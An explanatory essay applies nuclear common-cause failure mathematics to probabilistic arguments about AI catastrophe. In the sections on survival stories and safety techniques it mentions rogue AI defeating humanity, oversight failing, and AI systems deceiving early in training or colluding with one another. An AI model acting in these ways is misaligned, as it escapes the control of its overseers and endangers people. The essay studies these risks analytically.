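# Common-cause failure models and the probability that some route leads to AI catastrophe

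## Redundancy, shared causes and the many-routes argument

A common-cause failure occurs when one shared cause makes two or more components fail within the period that matters. Engineers who assess nuclear plants have studied such failures for decades, because the plants rely on duplicate equipment for safety and one shared cause can disable both the original and the duplicate. They quantify the risk with the beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models. The same mathematics applies to an argument some writers make about artificial intelligence, that it could cause a catastrophe by many separate routes, so at least one of them is very probably open. The strength of this argument depends on whether one shared cause could block all the routes at once.

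### Two pumps and a fault tree

Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, either of which can deliver all the water the plant needs in an emergency. The plant has redundancy, meaning more components than the job requires, so it can survive the loss of one. Each pump fails to start on one in every hundred demands (occasions when it is needed). If the failures are independent, meaning that one pump's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing, the chance that both fail on the same demand is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand.

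Now suppose that a technician calibrates both pumps from the same written procedure, and that on one demand in a thousand an error in the procedure has left both pumps unable to start. Each pump still fails once in a hundred demands overall. The procedure accounts for 0.001 of that figure, and the pump's own faults for about 0.009. A double failure now happens if the procedure is wrong, or if it is right and both pumps have faults of their own:

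0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

That is about eleven times the first answer. Testing the pumps one at a time would not reveal the increase, because each pump fails at the same rate as before.

The probability that A and B both happen equals the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. If A and B are independent, the second factor equals B's marginal probability, which is the probability of B averaged over everything else that might be true. If the two differ, the events are dependent. Each of the badly calibrated pumps has a marginal failure probability of 0.01, but once one has failed, the other fails with a probability of about 0.108, so it would be wrong to use the marginal probability as the second factor.

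Probabilistic risk assessment routinely involves such calculations. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, trace the combinations of equipment failure and human error that would let it develop, and estimate how often each combination should occur. Their main tool is the fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted "top event", such as "no water reaches the reactor", and works backwards to the basic failures that could cause it. Gates join the branches. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and for independent inputs its probability is the product of theirs. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input does, and for independent inputs its probability is one minus the product of the chances that each input does not occur.

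With A and B for the pumps' own faults and C for the bad procedure, the first pump fails if A or C occurs and the second if B or C occurs. The top event needs both pumps to fail:

(A or C) and (B or C) = (A and B) or C

The right-hand side shows how much redundancy helps. A third pump of the same kind would cut the chance of separate faults in every pump to less than one in a million, but it would not affect C if the same technician calibrated it from the same page.

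### Root cause and coupling factor

A common-cause failure requires a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the most basic reason a component failed, the problem someone would have had to fix to prevent the failure. The coupling factor is what exposes several components to the same cause, such as a shared design, procedure or maintenance crew.

A pressure vessel has two relief valves, each of which should open when the pressure climbs too high. A technician sets both with a gauge that reads low, so neither opens in time. The root cause is the faulty gauge, and the coupling factor is its use on both valves. If two crews had set the valves with separate gauges, the same fault would have affected only one valve, and the other would have relieved the pressure. Engineers can address either the root cause or the coupling factor, by looking for faulty gauges or by making sure that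 no gauge is used on both valves.

Eastern Air Lines Flight 855 came close to disaster in this way. The Lockheed L-1011, a three-engined airliner, left Miami for Nassau on 5 May 1983 with 172 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Eastern Airlines Inc. Lockheed L-1011, N334EA* describes what happened. At about 09:15 a warning light showed low oil pressure in engine 2, so the crew shut it down and turned back to Miami. On the way, the same light came on for the other two engines. Engine 3 flamed out at 09:28 and engine 1 five minutes later, while the crew was trying to restart engine 2. The aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 feet before the crew restarted engine 2, and it landed on that engine with nobody hurt.

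The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* traced the engines' loss of oil to missing O-ring seals on the master chip detectors, the fittings in the oil system that collect metal particles. Mechanics had left the seals off all of them. The board blamed the mechanics for not following the installation procedure and their supervisors for repeatedly failing to enforce it. The missing seals were the immediate cause, and the disregard of the procedure was the underlying cause. The coupling factor was the maintenance practice applied to every engine. The engines failed minutes apart, but this still counts as a common-cause failure because the definition requires only that components fail within a period that matters, which for an aircraft in the air is the rest of the flight.

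Older documents often use the term "common-mode" failure instead. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) does so in describing an incident that year at a nuclear plant in Ohio. The plant had lost its main supply of water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, and it needed the auxiliary supply. An operator who meant to start that supply early pressed the wrong two buttons, which isolated both generators from it. Both auxiliary pumps then ran too fast and shut down automatically. A supervisor corrected the mistake within about a minute, but the isolation valves on both lines stayed shut. The report identifies three common-mode failures in the incident, all within seven minutes of the reactor's shutdown.

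A failure mode is the manner in which a component fails, such as a pump overspeeding or a valve sticking. The wrong buttons were clearly one cause with two effects. For the pumps and the valves, the investigators knew that each pair had failed in the same manner, but most of the root causes of the equipment faults were still unsettled when they wrote. Two valves can stick for different reasons, and a single flood can make two pumps fail in different ways, by shorting out one's motor and clogging the other's intake. Nuclear analysts now prefer "common cause" because they need to estimate how often one cause disables several components, whatever the manner of failure. The newer term clearly fits what happened at the Salem plant in 1983. As the NRC's *Issue 75* records, both of the breakers that should have automatically shut down the reactor failed to open on 22 February and again on 25 February,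 and the NRC attributed this to excessive wear from improper maintenance of the relays that trip them.

At both Salem and Davis-Besse, the operators also fell back on equipment or action outside the failed set. At Salem they shut the reactor down by hand. At Davis-Besse the first pump to restore water ran on an electric motor, while the two that had tripped ran on steam. A backup that differs from the original lacks at least some of the coupling factors.

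### The argument from many routes

Models of catastrophic risk also have AND gates and OR gates, under the names "conjunctive" and "disjunctive". *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines both. In a conjunctive model, a disaster requires several conditions to hold together, so it is at most as probable as the least probable condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable condition. The entry cites the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the first kind, since he treats existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI as the intersection of six conditions, and Nate Soares for the second. It adds that both kinds simplify, and that a real disaster may have conditions of both sorts.

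Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posts online as So8res. In So8res (2022), *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he argues that most possible futures contain ruin and that survival is a narrow target. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He wrote the post for readers who thought he saw ruin as the narrow target. He puts the probability of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

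The argument runs through a list of things that must go right, under three headings:

- **The state of the world.** Some way of using an early AGI must exist that would prevent the destruction of the world. A leading organisation must know of it, accept it, and have time to build an aligned system, one that reliably does what its builders intend. That probably means several years without a rival, or rivals who are all very cautious. Governments must not get in the way.
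- **The technical work.** Alignment researchers must be central to how AGI is built, and must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it. They must do much of this before there is an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying a misaligned one for long enough.
- **The organisations.** The first teams to reach AGI must be able to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under heavy time pressure. They must notice warning signs, and they must neither split up nor leak what they know.

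Survival requires all of these to go well, so any one failure is enough for ruin, which makes ruin the output of an OR gate. Soares doesn't assign a probability to any single item. As an invented example, if there were ten independent requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met, the probability of survival would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. He considers only misalignment, not misuse, because he expects people who had met all these requirements to behave reasonably.

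Soares does not claim that the items are independent. He says some trade off against others, because a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination. He also raises the main objection to his argument, which is that he may be committing the "multiple-stage fallacy" about survival, having warned against it in the past. Somebody commits this fallacy by splitting an event into many stages, giving each a fairly low probability, and multiplying them into a tiny number while ignoring the links between the stages.

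He concedes that the items are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence. A civilisation that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others, so survival is more probable than the product of the separate chances. He also concedes that listing more problems cannot push his estimate of survival below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's future competence. But he argues that this probability is small, citing the US federal government's response to COVID-19, including a ban on private testing, and the small share of AI research that goes into alignment. Asked which single known variable could defeat the whole argument, he names whether humanity will rapidly become "much more competent about AGI than it appears to be about everything else".

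Soares has already identified a common cause and estimated it, but the estimate is the weak part. One government's handling of one pandemic is thin evidence about how several governments and companies will handle a different problem over decades, and Soares doesn't explain how to turn that evidence into a number.

Readers objected that competence is not the only such variable. One argued in a comment that a model with many routes to ruin does not make ruin very likely unless there is also reason to think that nothing outside the model could make it inapplicable. For example, deep learning, the technique behind current AI, might stall for decades; computing power might stop getting cheaper; regulation might cripple research; or alignment might turn out to be easy. Adding detail to the list of routes does not change how likely any of these are.

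The same commenter gave two cases in which extreme confidence is justified. We can be confident that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine because the laws of physics rule out every design, including those nobody has thought of, not because we can list many ways such a machine might break down. We can be confident that the next flight will land safely because of the record of millions of flights. No comparable law or record supports extreme confidence that AGI will lead to ruin.

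Another reader replied with rough estimates of below 5% for a stall lasting decades, below 10% for timely and effective regulation, and below 10% for easy alignment. This reader also thought that if computing stopped getting cheaper, the delay would be only a few years. Even if those guesses are right, they sum to as much as 25%, which is enough to cast doubt on a probability of ruin above 90% but not on one above 50%. The two readers turned out to roughly agree on this, since the objector was disputing only figures above 90% and the other reader was defending only the claim that ruin is more likely than not.

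In the comments under Soares's post, RAB listed further conditions that the model leaves out, including an early accident that provokes a huge effort to avert disaster, and very slow growth in AI capabilities. Another commenter, titotal, identified an unstated premise that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended the premise by arguing that human scientific ability is a poor accident of evolution and that machines will far exceed it. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook some 2,500 years of human play at the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself, and called this a strong hint but not proof. In the fault tree, the premise enters at an AND gate above the OR gate that combines the routes, so if it is false, every route through a rogue AI is blocked, however many there are.

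### From components to routes

A route here is one way AI could cause a catastrophe. It is open if it would cause one and blocked otherwise. A set of routes behaves like a redundant system because one open route is enough to cause a catastrophe, just as one working pump is enough to deliver water.

| Reliability analysis | Many-routes argument |
|---|---|
| Component | Route |
| The component works | The route is open |
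| The component fails | The route is blocked |
| At least one component works, so the system works | At least one route is open, so catastrophe occurs |
| Every component fails, so the system fails | Every route is blocked, so no catastrophe occurs |
| Common cause | Defeater |

When the components are routes to AI catastrophe, a component failure is good. A plant engineer fears a common cause that disables every component, but for anyone who hopes to avoid an AI catastrophe, a common cause that blocks every route is the best thing that could happen. The same applies to Soares's list, where each requirement that humanity meets is a blocked route, and so a failed component.

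Suppose there are n routes, each open with probability p and blocked with probability q = 1 − p. If the routes are independent, the probability that all of them are blocked is qⁿ, by the same multiplication that gave one in ten thousand for two pumps. If p stays the same, a shared cause of blockage raises that probability above qⁿ.

A defeater is a condition that blocks routes. A full defeater is certain to block all of them, as the wrong procedure stopped both pumps, and c is its probability. A partial defeater blocks only some routes. A leaky defeater blocks each route only with some probability. The conditions raised in the replies to Soares differ in type. If rogue AI could never defeat humanity, that would be a full defeater for a list of only rogue-AI routes. Easy alignment comes close to being a full defeater for the routes Soares counts, but it is only partial for a longer list that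 includes misuse, because an AI that does exactly what its user wants doesn't protect against a malicious user. A stall in deep learning is a full defeater only if it outlasts the period in question, and even a twenty-year stall might not outlast "our lifetimes".

General competence, the link that Soares chose, is leaky, because competent people solve most of their problems but not all of them. He concedes that a longer list of requirements cannot push the probability of survival below the chance that humanity is competent, but this holds exactly only if competence is a full defeater. Because competence is leaky, each added requirement lowers that limit slightly. Suppose the chance of a competent humanity is 5%, and that a competent humanity would meet each requirement with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. With ten requirements, competence contributes 0.05 × 0.99¹⁰, or about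 4.5 percentage points, to the probability of survival. With a hundred requirements, it contributes about 1.8.

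## Which way dependence moves the total

If the probability of each event is held fixed, positive dependence makes a catastrophe more probable when it requires all of the events, and less probable when it requires only one of them. Suppose two safeguards each fail with a probability of 0.1, and a catastrophe happens only if both fail. Its probability is 0.01 if the safeguards are independent and 0.1 if they always fail together. Suppose instead that two routes are each open with a probability of 0.1, and one open route is enough. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.19 if the routes are independent and 0.1 if they are always open together. So whether correlation between AI risks raises or lowers the total depends on whether the model lists safeguards that must all fail or routes that are each sufficient.

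### Associated events

Two events are positively dependent when the probability that both happen is greater than the product of their marginal probabilities. Larger sets of events need a stronger condition, such as association, which Esary, Proschan and Walkup defined in the Boeing research note *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (1966). They developed its properties in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967).

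Let X₁ equal 1 if route 1 is blocked and 0 if it is open, and likewise for the other routes. A function of these variables is nondecreasing if blocking one more route never lowers its value. The variables are associated if, for every pair of nondecreasing functions f and g,

E[f × g] ≥ E[f] × E[g]

where E means the average value. To get a result about routes, let f be X₁ and let g be the product of all the other X's, which equals 1 only if all the other routes are blocked. The average of a variable that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it equals 1, so the condition becomes

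P(all blocked) ≥ P(route 1 blocked) × P(all the others blocked)

Repeating the step on the remaining routes gives

P(all blocked) ≥ q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

and therefore

P(at least one open) ≤ 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If the routes are independent, both lines become equalities. The same argument applies to safeguards, with "failed" in place of "blocked", so the probability that all of them fail is at least the product of their separate failure probabilities.

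Esary and colleagues also show that independent variables are associated, and that so are any nondecreasing functions of associated variables. Suppose each route is blocked if either its own cause or a shared defeater occurs, and all these causes are independent of one another. Each cause can only block routes, so the routes are associated. The same reasoning applies to the two pumps calibrated from one faulty procedure. It does not apply to a cause that blocks one route and opens another, such as a ban that ends open research but drives the work into secret military programmes.

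Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, calls the two inequalities "dependence duality". Li studied AI systems that check network traffic in stages, where an error at any stage spoils the result. In one worked example, two stages each fail 5% of the time, and their failures have a correlation of 0.298, the average Li measured. At least one stage then fails 8.3% of the time, compared with 9.75% under independence. If the stages were backups for each other, so that the system failed only when both did, the correlation would raise the failure probability from 0.25% to 1.67%. Both probabilities change by about 1.4 percentage points, but this lowers the first by about 15% and makes the second almost seven times as large. Li calculated the backup case as an illustration and did not test such a system.

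Positive correlation between every pair of events does not guarantee association. Li shows this with three events, which we can treat as three routes, each open half the time. Suppose there is a 4% chance that all three are blocked, a 69% chance that exactly one is open, and a 27% chance that all three are open. Any two routes are then open together 27% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected under independence. Yet the probability that at least one is open is 96%, compared with 87.5% under independence. Li gives another distribution with the same marginal probabilities and pairwise overlaps in which that probability is 73%, so examining the routes two at a time cannot distinguish the two cases.

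### When every safeguard must fail

Defence in depth means using several protections so that the system stays safe if some of them fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques, each with a 0.1 probability of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 0.1, and nine of the ten techniques add no protection.

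To find out how much real techniques overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven of them:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs.
- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF)** uses ratings from an AI that follows written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** trains a strong model under a weaker supervisor.
- **Debate** has two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
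- **Representation engineering** finds and alters the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined results.

They then asked whether each technique was prone to each of seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. The seven are a "safety tax" (added expense or lost performance) that developers won't accept, extreme or sudden gains in capability, deception that emerges early in training, collusion between AIs, emergent misalignment (bad behaviour across many areas after training on one narrow task), outputs that are about as hard to evaluate as to produce, and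 dangerous generalisation from training to new situations. The table gives their judgements.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability gains | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
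| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five failure modes. Dung and Mai trace most of this overlap to the standard training process that all three use, which makes that process a coupling factor. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation, so the pair looks more promising, if developers can combine them. Dangerous generalisation affects every technique except Scientist AI.

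Dung and Mai ran no experiments, and they call their conclusions exploratory and uncertain. Some of their judgements are also inconsistent. In their table they mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they say that AIs working on separate subtasks may be prone to both. More importantly, a shared failure mode means only that each technique might fail in the same condition. Without the probability of that condition, and the probability that each technique fails in it, nobody can place the chance that they all fail within the range from one in ten billion to 0.1.

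Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the same structure to humanity's survival over the next few thousand years. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive AI:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
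- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy it.

Doom requires all four stories to fail. Cappelen and colleagues multiply the probability that the technical plateau fails by the probability that the cultural plateau fails given that the technical one has, and so on for the other two. If each story has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is one in ten thousand. They consider the 90% figures unreasonably confident and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%.

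Each factor after the first is conditional on the earlier failures, so the multiplication does not assume independence. Any dependence has to enter through the probabilities people choose. Someone who gives oversight a 50% chance of working before considering alignment should probably give it less after learning that alignment has failed. Cappelen and colleagues say that each story faces structurally independent challenges, but they concede some overlap between alignment and oversight. For example, AI systems in strategic conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to control.

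In a reply, Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, keeps the formula but questions the 50% for oversight. People will probably need AI to oversee very powerful AI, and that works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. Grossi therefore divides oversight's 50% equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. If alignment has failed, only the methods that don't need it can work, so the chance that oversight fails rises to 75%:

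0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

Grossi describes this as roughly a 33% increase. The rise is 3.125 percentage points, which is 50% of the original 6.25% and a third of the new figure. Grossi then adds a research ban as a crude form of oversight that works only if the cultural plateau has succeeded. Dividing the 50% three ways brings the probability of doom to about 10.4%.

These adjustments are weaker than they look. The 50% in the original calculation was already conditional on the failure of alignment, so it should not have included methods that need aligned AI. Grossi also assumes that aligned AI would guarantee oversight, so a 50% chance of alignment would account for the whole 50% for oversight and leave nothing for other methods. But Grossi does identify a plausible coupling factor, and it moves the total in the direction expected from association. If 50% were each story's marginal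 probability of failure, full dependence would raise the probability of doom to 50%.

### When one open route is enough

For routes, the marginal probabilities alone set limits on the total. As in any disjunctive model, catastrophe is at least as probable as the most probable route. It is at most as probable as the sum of all the routes' probabilities, because the sum counts every case with two or more open routes more than once. Since no probability exceeds 1,

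largest p ≤ P(at least one open) ≤ the smaller of 1 and p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

These bounds need no model of dependence, but they can be very wide. With five routes, each open with a probability of 0.2, they run from 20% to 100%. If the routes are independent, the total is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If they are associated, the total lies between 20% and 67%, so assuming independence gives the highest possible answer.

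Totals above 67% require negative dependence, in which one route is more likely to be open when others are blocked. For two routes, the total is

p₁ + q₁ × P(route 2 open given route 1 blocked)

The total probability is higher than it would be under independence if the second route is more likely to be open when the first is blocked than it is overall. This could happen if malicious users who can't get help with one kind of attack turn to another, or if defenders take staff off one problem to work on a more urgent one.

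The probability of catastrophe reaches its upper bound in an extreme case, where defenders always have the resources to block exactly four of the five routes and each route is equally likely to be the one left open. Each route is open with a probability of 0.2, as before, but one is always open, so catastrophe is certain. Choosing four routes out of five is sampling without replacement, and Joag-Dev and Proschan's *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications* applies the theory of negative association, the counterpart of association, to such sampling. An argument from many routes would therefore be stronger than the independent calculation suggests if safety work mostly moved a fixed amount of protection around, and weaker if it mostly improved conditions for every route at once.

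### The ceiling set by a full defeater

Every case in which some route is open is a case without a full defeater. If the defeater's probability is c,

P(at least one open) ≤ 1 − c

This limit holds for any number of routes, however they depend on one another. Suppose again that each route has a marginal probability of 0.2 of being open, but now there is a full defeater with a probability of 0.3. Each route must then be open with a probability of 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.286, when the defeater is absent. If the routes are otherwise independent, the totals are as follows.

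| Number of routes | Independent routes | Routes with a full defeater, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 57% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 69.9% |
| 50 | over 99.99% | 70.0% |

After about twenty routes, adding more barely changes the total. A leaky defeater doesn't cap the total this way, because with enough routes one will probably get past it.

The total also depends on whether the 0.2 is a marginal or a conditional probability. Someone who imagines a route in detail may estimate its probability while assuming, without noticing, that no defeater holds. The 0.2 is then conditional, and the marginal probability is only 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. With five routes, the total is 0.7 × 0.67, or 47%, instead of 57%.

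The four survival stories are full defeaters if each one would block every route on the list. Cappelen and colleagues define the technical plateau broadly enough to block the two routes they consider most salient, misuse by terrorists and rogue AI. When several full defeaters are possible, c is the probability that at least one holds. In the 50% example, c is 93.75%, which leaves a ceiling of 6.25%, the same number Cappelen and colleagues calculated as the probability of doom.

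In a commentary on their work, Dung argues that the calculation gives only an upper bound, because the list may omit ways to survive. His example is a world of many powerful AI systems that prevent one another from taking control. He adds that lists of routes to catastrophe give only a lower bound, since they may omit routes. He recommends using both methods, because a lower bound above the upper bound would show a mistake in at least one of them. Responding to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their figure is an upper bound, but doubt it is much too high, because they think their stories cover most of the plausible ways to survive.

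The same reasoning applies to the rough estimates that a reader of Soares's post gave for a long stall in AI, effective regulation and easy alignment. If each of these would prevent ruin on its own and had the highest probability the reader allowed, the bounds used for routes would put the probability that at least one holds between 10% and 25%. The maximum probability of ruin would then be between 75% and 90%. Anyone who puts ruin above 90% must therefore put the probability that at least one sufficient safeguard holds below 10%, counting those nobody has thought of.

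### The geometric mean in the Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear analysts had to choose a figure between independence and full dependence before they had much data on common-cause failures. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) estimated the risk of accidents at US commercial nuclear plants. *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981) describes its method. For the lower bound, the study multiplied the components' failure probabilities, as if the failures were independent. For the upper bound, it used the smallest of those probabilities, because the components can't all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails. For general cases, which it called "loose coupling", it used the geometric mean of the two bounds, the square root of their product. It justified this by assuming a lognormal distribution between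 the bounds (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), whose median is the geometric mean.

For two pumps that each fail once in a hundred demands, the bounds on the probability that both fail are 0.0001 and 0.01, and their geometric mean is 0.001. That is close to the 0.00108 for the two pumps with the shared calibration procedure, but only because the example put the chance of a faulty procedure at 0.001. If that chance were 0.0001 or 0.005, the probability that both fail would be about 0.0002 or 0.005, making the geometric mean five times too high in the first case and five times too low in the second. The method gives the same answer in all three cases because it uses only the pumps' individual failure rates, which don't change.

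Samanta and Mitra repeat the criticism that Lewis and colleagues made in a review of the study, that the choice of the geometric mean was arbitrary and the lower bound was often absurdly low. A very low bound pulls the estimate down, so the method underestimates joint failures more as the individual components become more reliable. Samanta and Mitra add that the method uses no data on dependent failures and treats all kinds of dependence alike. Lewis and colleagues still thought that most models would not give wildly different answers, and that using one was justified if the analyst estimated and stated the uncertainty from choosing it.

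That uncertainty can be large. Samanta and Mitra tried six distributions between the bounds because no data favoured any one of them. For the two pumps, a normal distribution puts the median halfway between the bounds on a linear scale, at about 0.005, which is five times the lognormal figure.

For five routes, each blocked with a probability of 0.8, the study's method puts the probability that all are blocked between 0.8⁵ = 0.328 and 0.8. The lower bound assumes that negative dependence is impossible; without that assumption it would be zero. The method then takes the geometric mean of the two bounds, 0.512, which gives a 49% probability of catastrophe. The 0.8 is the only information about AI used to calculate the 49%. Other midpoints are just as reasonable. The ordinary average of 0.328 and 0.8 gives a 44% probability of catastrophe, and the geometric mean of the bounds on catastrophe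 itself, 20% and 67%, gives 37%.

The geometric mean is also incompatible with a full defeater. For n routes, it gives a probability of 0.8 to the power (n + 1)/2 that all are blocked, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The probability of catastrophe is then 90% for twenty routes and 99.7% for fifty, even though a defeater with a probability of 0.3 would cap it at 70%. A midpoint depends only on the bounds, so choosing a point between them on evidence requires an estimate of how often failures share a cause. The beta factor supplies this estimate and ranges from 0 for independence to 1 for full dependence.

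## The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model describes dependence with a single number. β is the share of a component's failure probability that comes from shared causes, and the model assumes that a shared cause always disables every component in the group. If Q_t is the total probability that a component fails, the model splits it in two:

Q_t = (1 − β)Q_t + βQ_t

The first part covers failures of that component alone, and the second covers failures of the whole group.

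Take two pumps with Q_t = 0.01 and β = 0.1. Shared causes disable both pumps with a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and each pump fails on its own with a probability of 0.009. The probability that both fail is

0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011

compared with 0.0001 if they were independent. This is the same answer as for the two pumps calibrated from one faulty procedure, because the procedure accounted for a tenth of each pump's failures. An analyst who had never heard of the procedure could still reach it, given evidence that a tenth of such pumps' failures have shared causes. The model doesn't require anyone to know what those causes are.

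Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974), though later writers usually cite the version he presented at a modelling conference in Pittsburgh in 1975. Analysts can try to estimate β from failure records, unlike the geometric mean in the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

US nuclear plant operators have mostly replaced the beta-factor model with the multiple Greek letter model, according to the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's analysts. According to the handbook, the simpler beta-factor model is still useful when data on common-cause failures are scarce. Outside nuclear power, IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, also uses the beta factor.

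### Why more pumps barely help

By the same calculation, the probability that all n pumps fail is βQ_t + ((1 − β)Q_t)ⁿ, where only the second term shrinks as n grows.

| Pumps | All fail, independent | All fail, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010007 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100001 |

With β = 0.1, adding a second pump cuts the probability of total failure by a factor of about nine. A third pump reduces it by another 7%, and a fourth by less than a tenth of 1%. No number of pumps can bring it below 0.001. Halving β to 0.05, perhaps by giving each pump its own maintenance crew, would lower it to about 0.0006 with only two pumps.

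This floor makes the model useful for finding the groups of components that deserve a closer look. In NRC procedures from 1988, which Fleming co-wrote, the analyst replaces each component's failure in the fault tree with an OR gate that has two inputs, the component's own failure and a shared event that disables the whole group. The shared event's probability is β times the component's failure probability, with β set to 0.1 or some other deliberately high value. Programs that solve large fault trees discard combinations of failures below some cutoff probability, so they might drop the combination of three independent pump failures, at one in a million. They are much more likely to keep the shared event, at one in a thousand. If that event turns out to matter, the analyst studies the group with a more detailed model and real data.

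The model loses no accuracy for a group of two, because any cause that disables more than one component disables both. In a larger group, a shared cause may disable some components and leave others working. Suppose shared causes account for a tenth of each pump's failures in a group of four, but only a quarter of those shared-cause failures come from causes that disable all four. The probability that all four fail together is about 0.00025, so the beta-factor model's estimate of 0.001 is four times too high. In NUREG/CR-5485, later guidelines on common-cause modelling, the NRC judged the model reasonable for up to three or four components and conservative for larger groups.

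"Conservative" here means that the model overstates the chance that every component fails, which is the safer mistake to make about a power plant. When the components are routes to AI catastrophe, overstating the chance that every route is blocked understates the probability of catastrophe. Lists of routes often have more than four entries, and the model understates that probability if some of the shared causes behind β are only partial defeaters.

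### The exact formula for routes

For routes, the shared cause is a full defeater with probability c. If it doesn't hold, each route is blocked with some probability r, independently of the others. The average over the two cases has to equal q, the marginal probability that a route is blocked:

q = c + (1 − c)r

Solving for r gives

r = (q − c) / (1 − c)

Since β is the share of q that comes from the defeater, c = βq. The probability that all n routes are blocked is then

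P(all blocked) = c + (1 − c)rⁿ

and the probability of catastrophe is one minus this.

If five routes are each open with probability 0.2, q is 0.8. If β is 0.5, c is 0.4 and r is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.667. The probability that all five are blocked is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.667⁵, or about 0.479, so the probability of catastrophe is 52%. The table gives the results for other values of β, and for twenty routes.

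| β | Probability of a full defeater | Chance a route is open if there is no defeater | Catastrophe, 5 routes | Catastrophe, 20 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 22% | 65% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 33% | 52% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 72% | 71% | 28% | 28% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

The third column rises because the marginal probability stays at 20%. At β = 1, the only uncertainty is whether the defeater holds and blocks every route or fails and leaves them all open.

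β has another interpretation here. A full defeater blocks any given route for certain, so c / q is the probability that the defeater holds, given that one particular route is blocked. Someone who thinks β is 0.5 should therefore react strongly to learning that a single route is blocked, since there would then be an even chance that a defeater has blocked all of them.

A β of 0.1 made the joint failure of two pumps eleven times as likely, but it lowers the probability of catastrophe from five routes by only two percentage points. The difference comes from how often the components fail. Independent components all fail together with probability qⁿ, and the shared cause contributes βq, so the ratio of the shared cause to coincidence is β / qⁿ⁻¹. For the two pumps this is 0.1 / 0.01, so the shared cause contributes ten times as much as coincidence. For the five routes it is 0.1 / 0.8⁴, or about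 0.24, because five routes that are each blocked 80% of the time will all be blocked fairly often without any shared cause. With twenty routes, it is rare for all of them to be blocked by coincidence, so the same β matters more and raises the probability that all are blocked from 1.2% to 8.7%.

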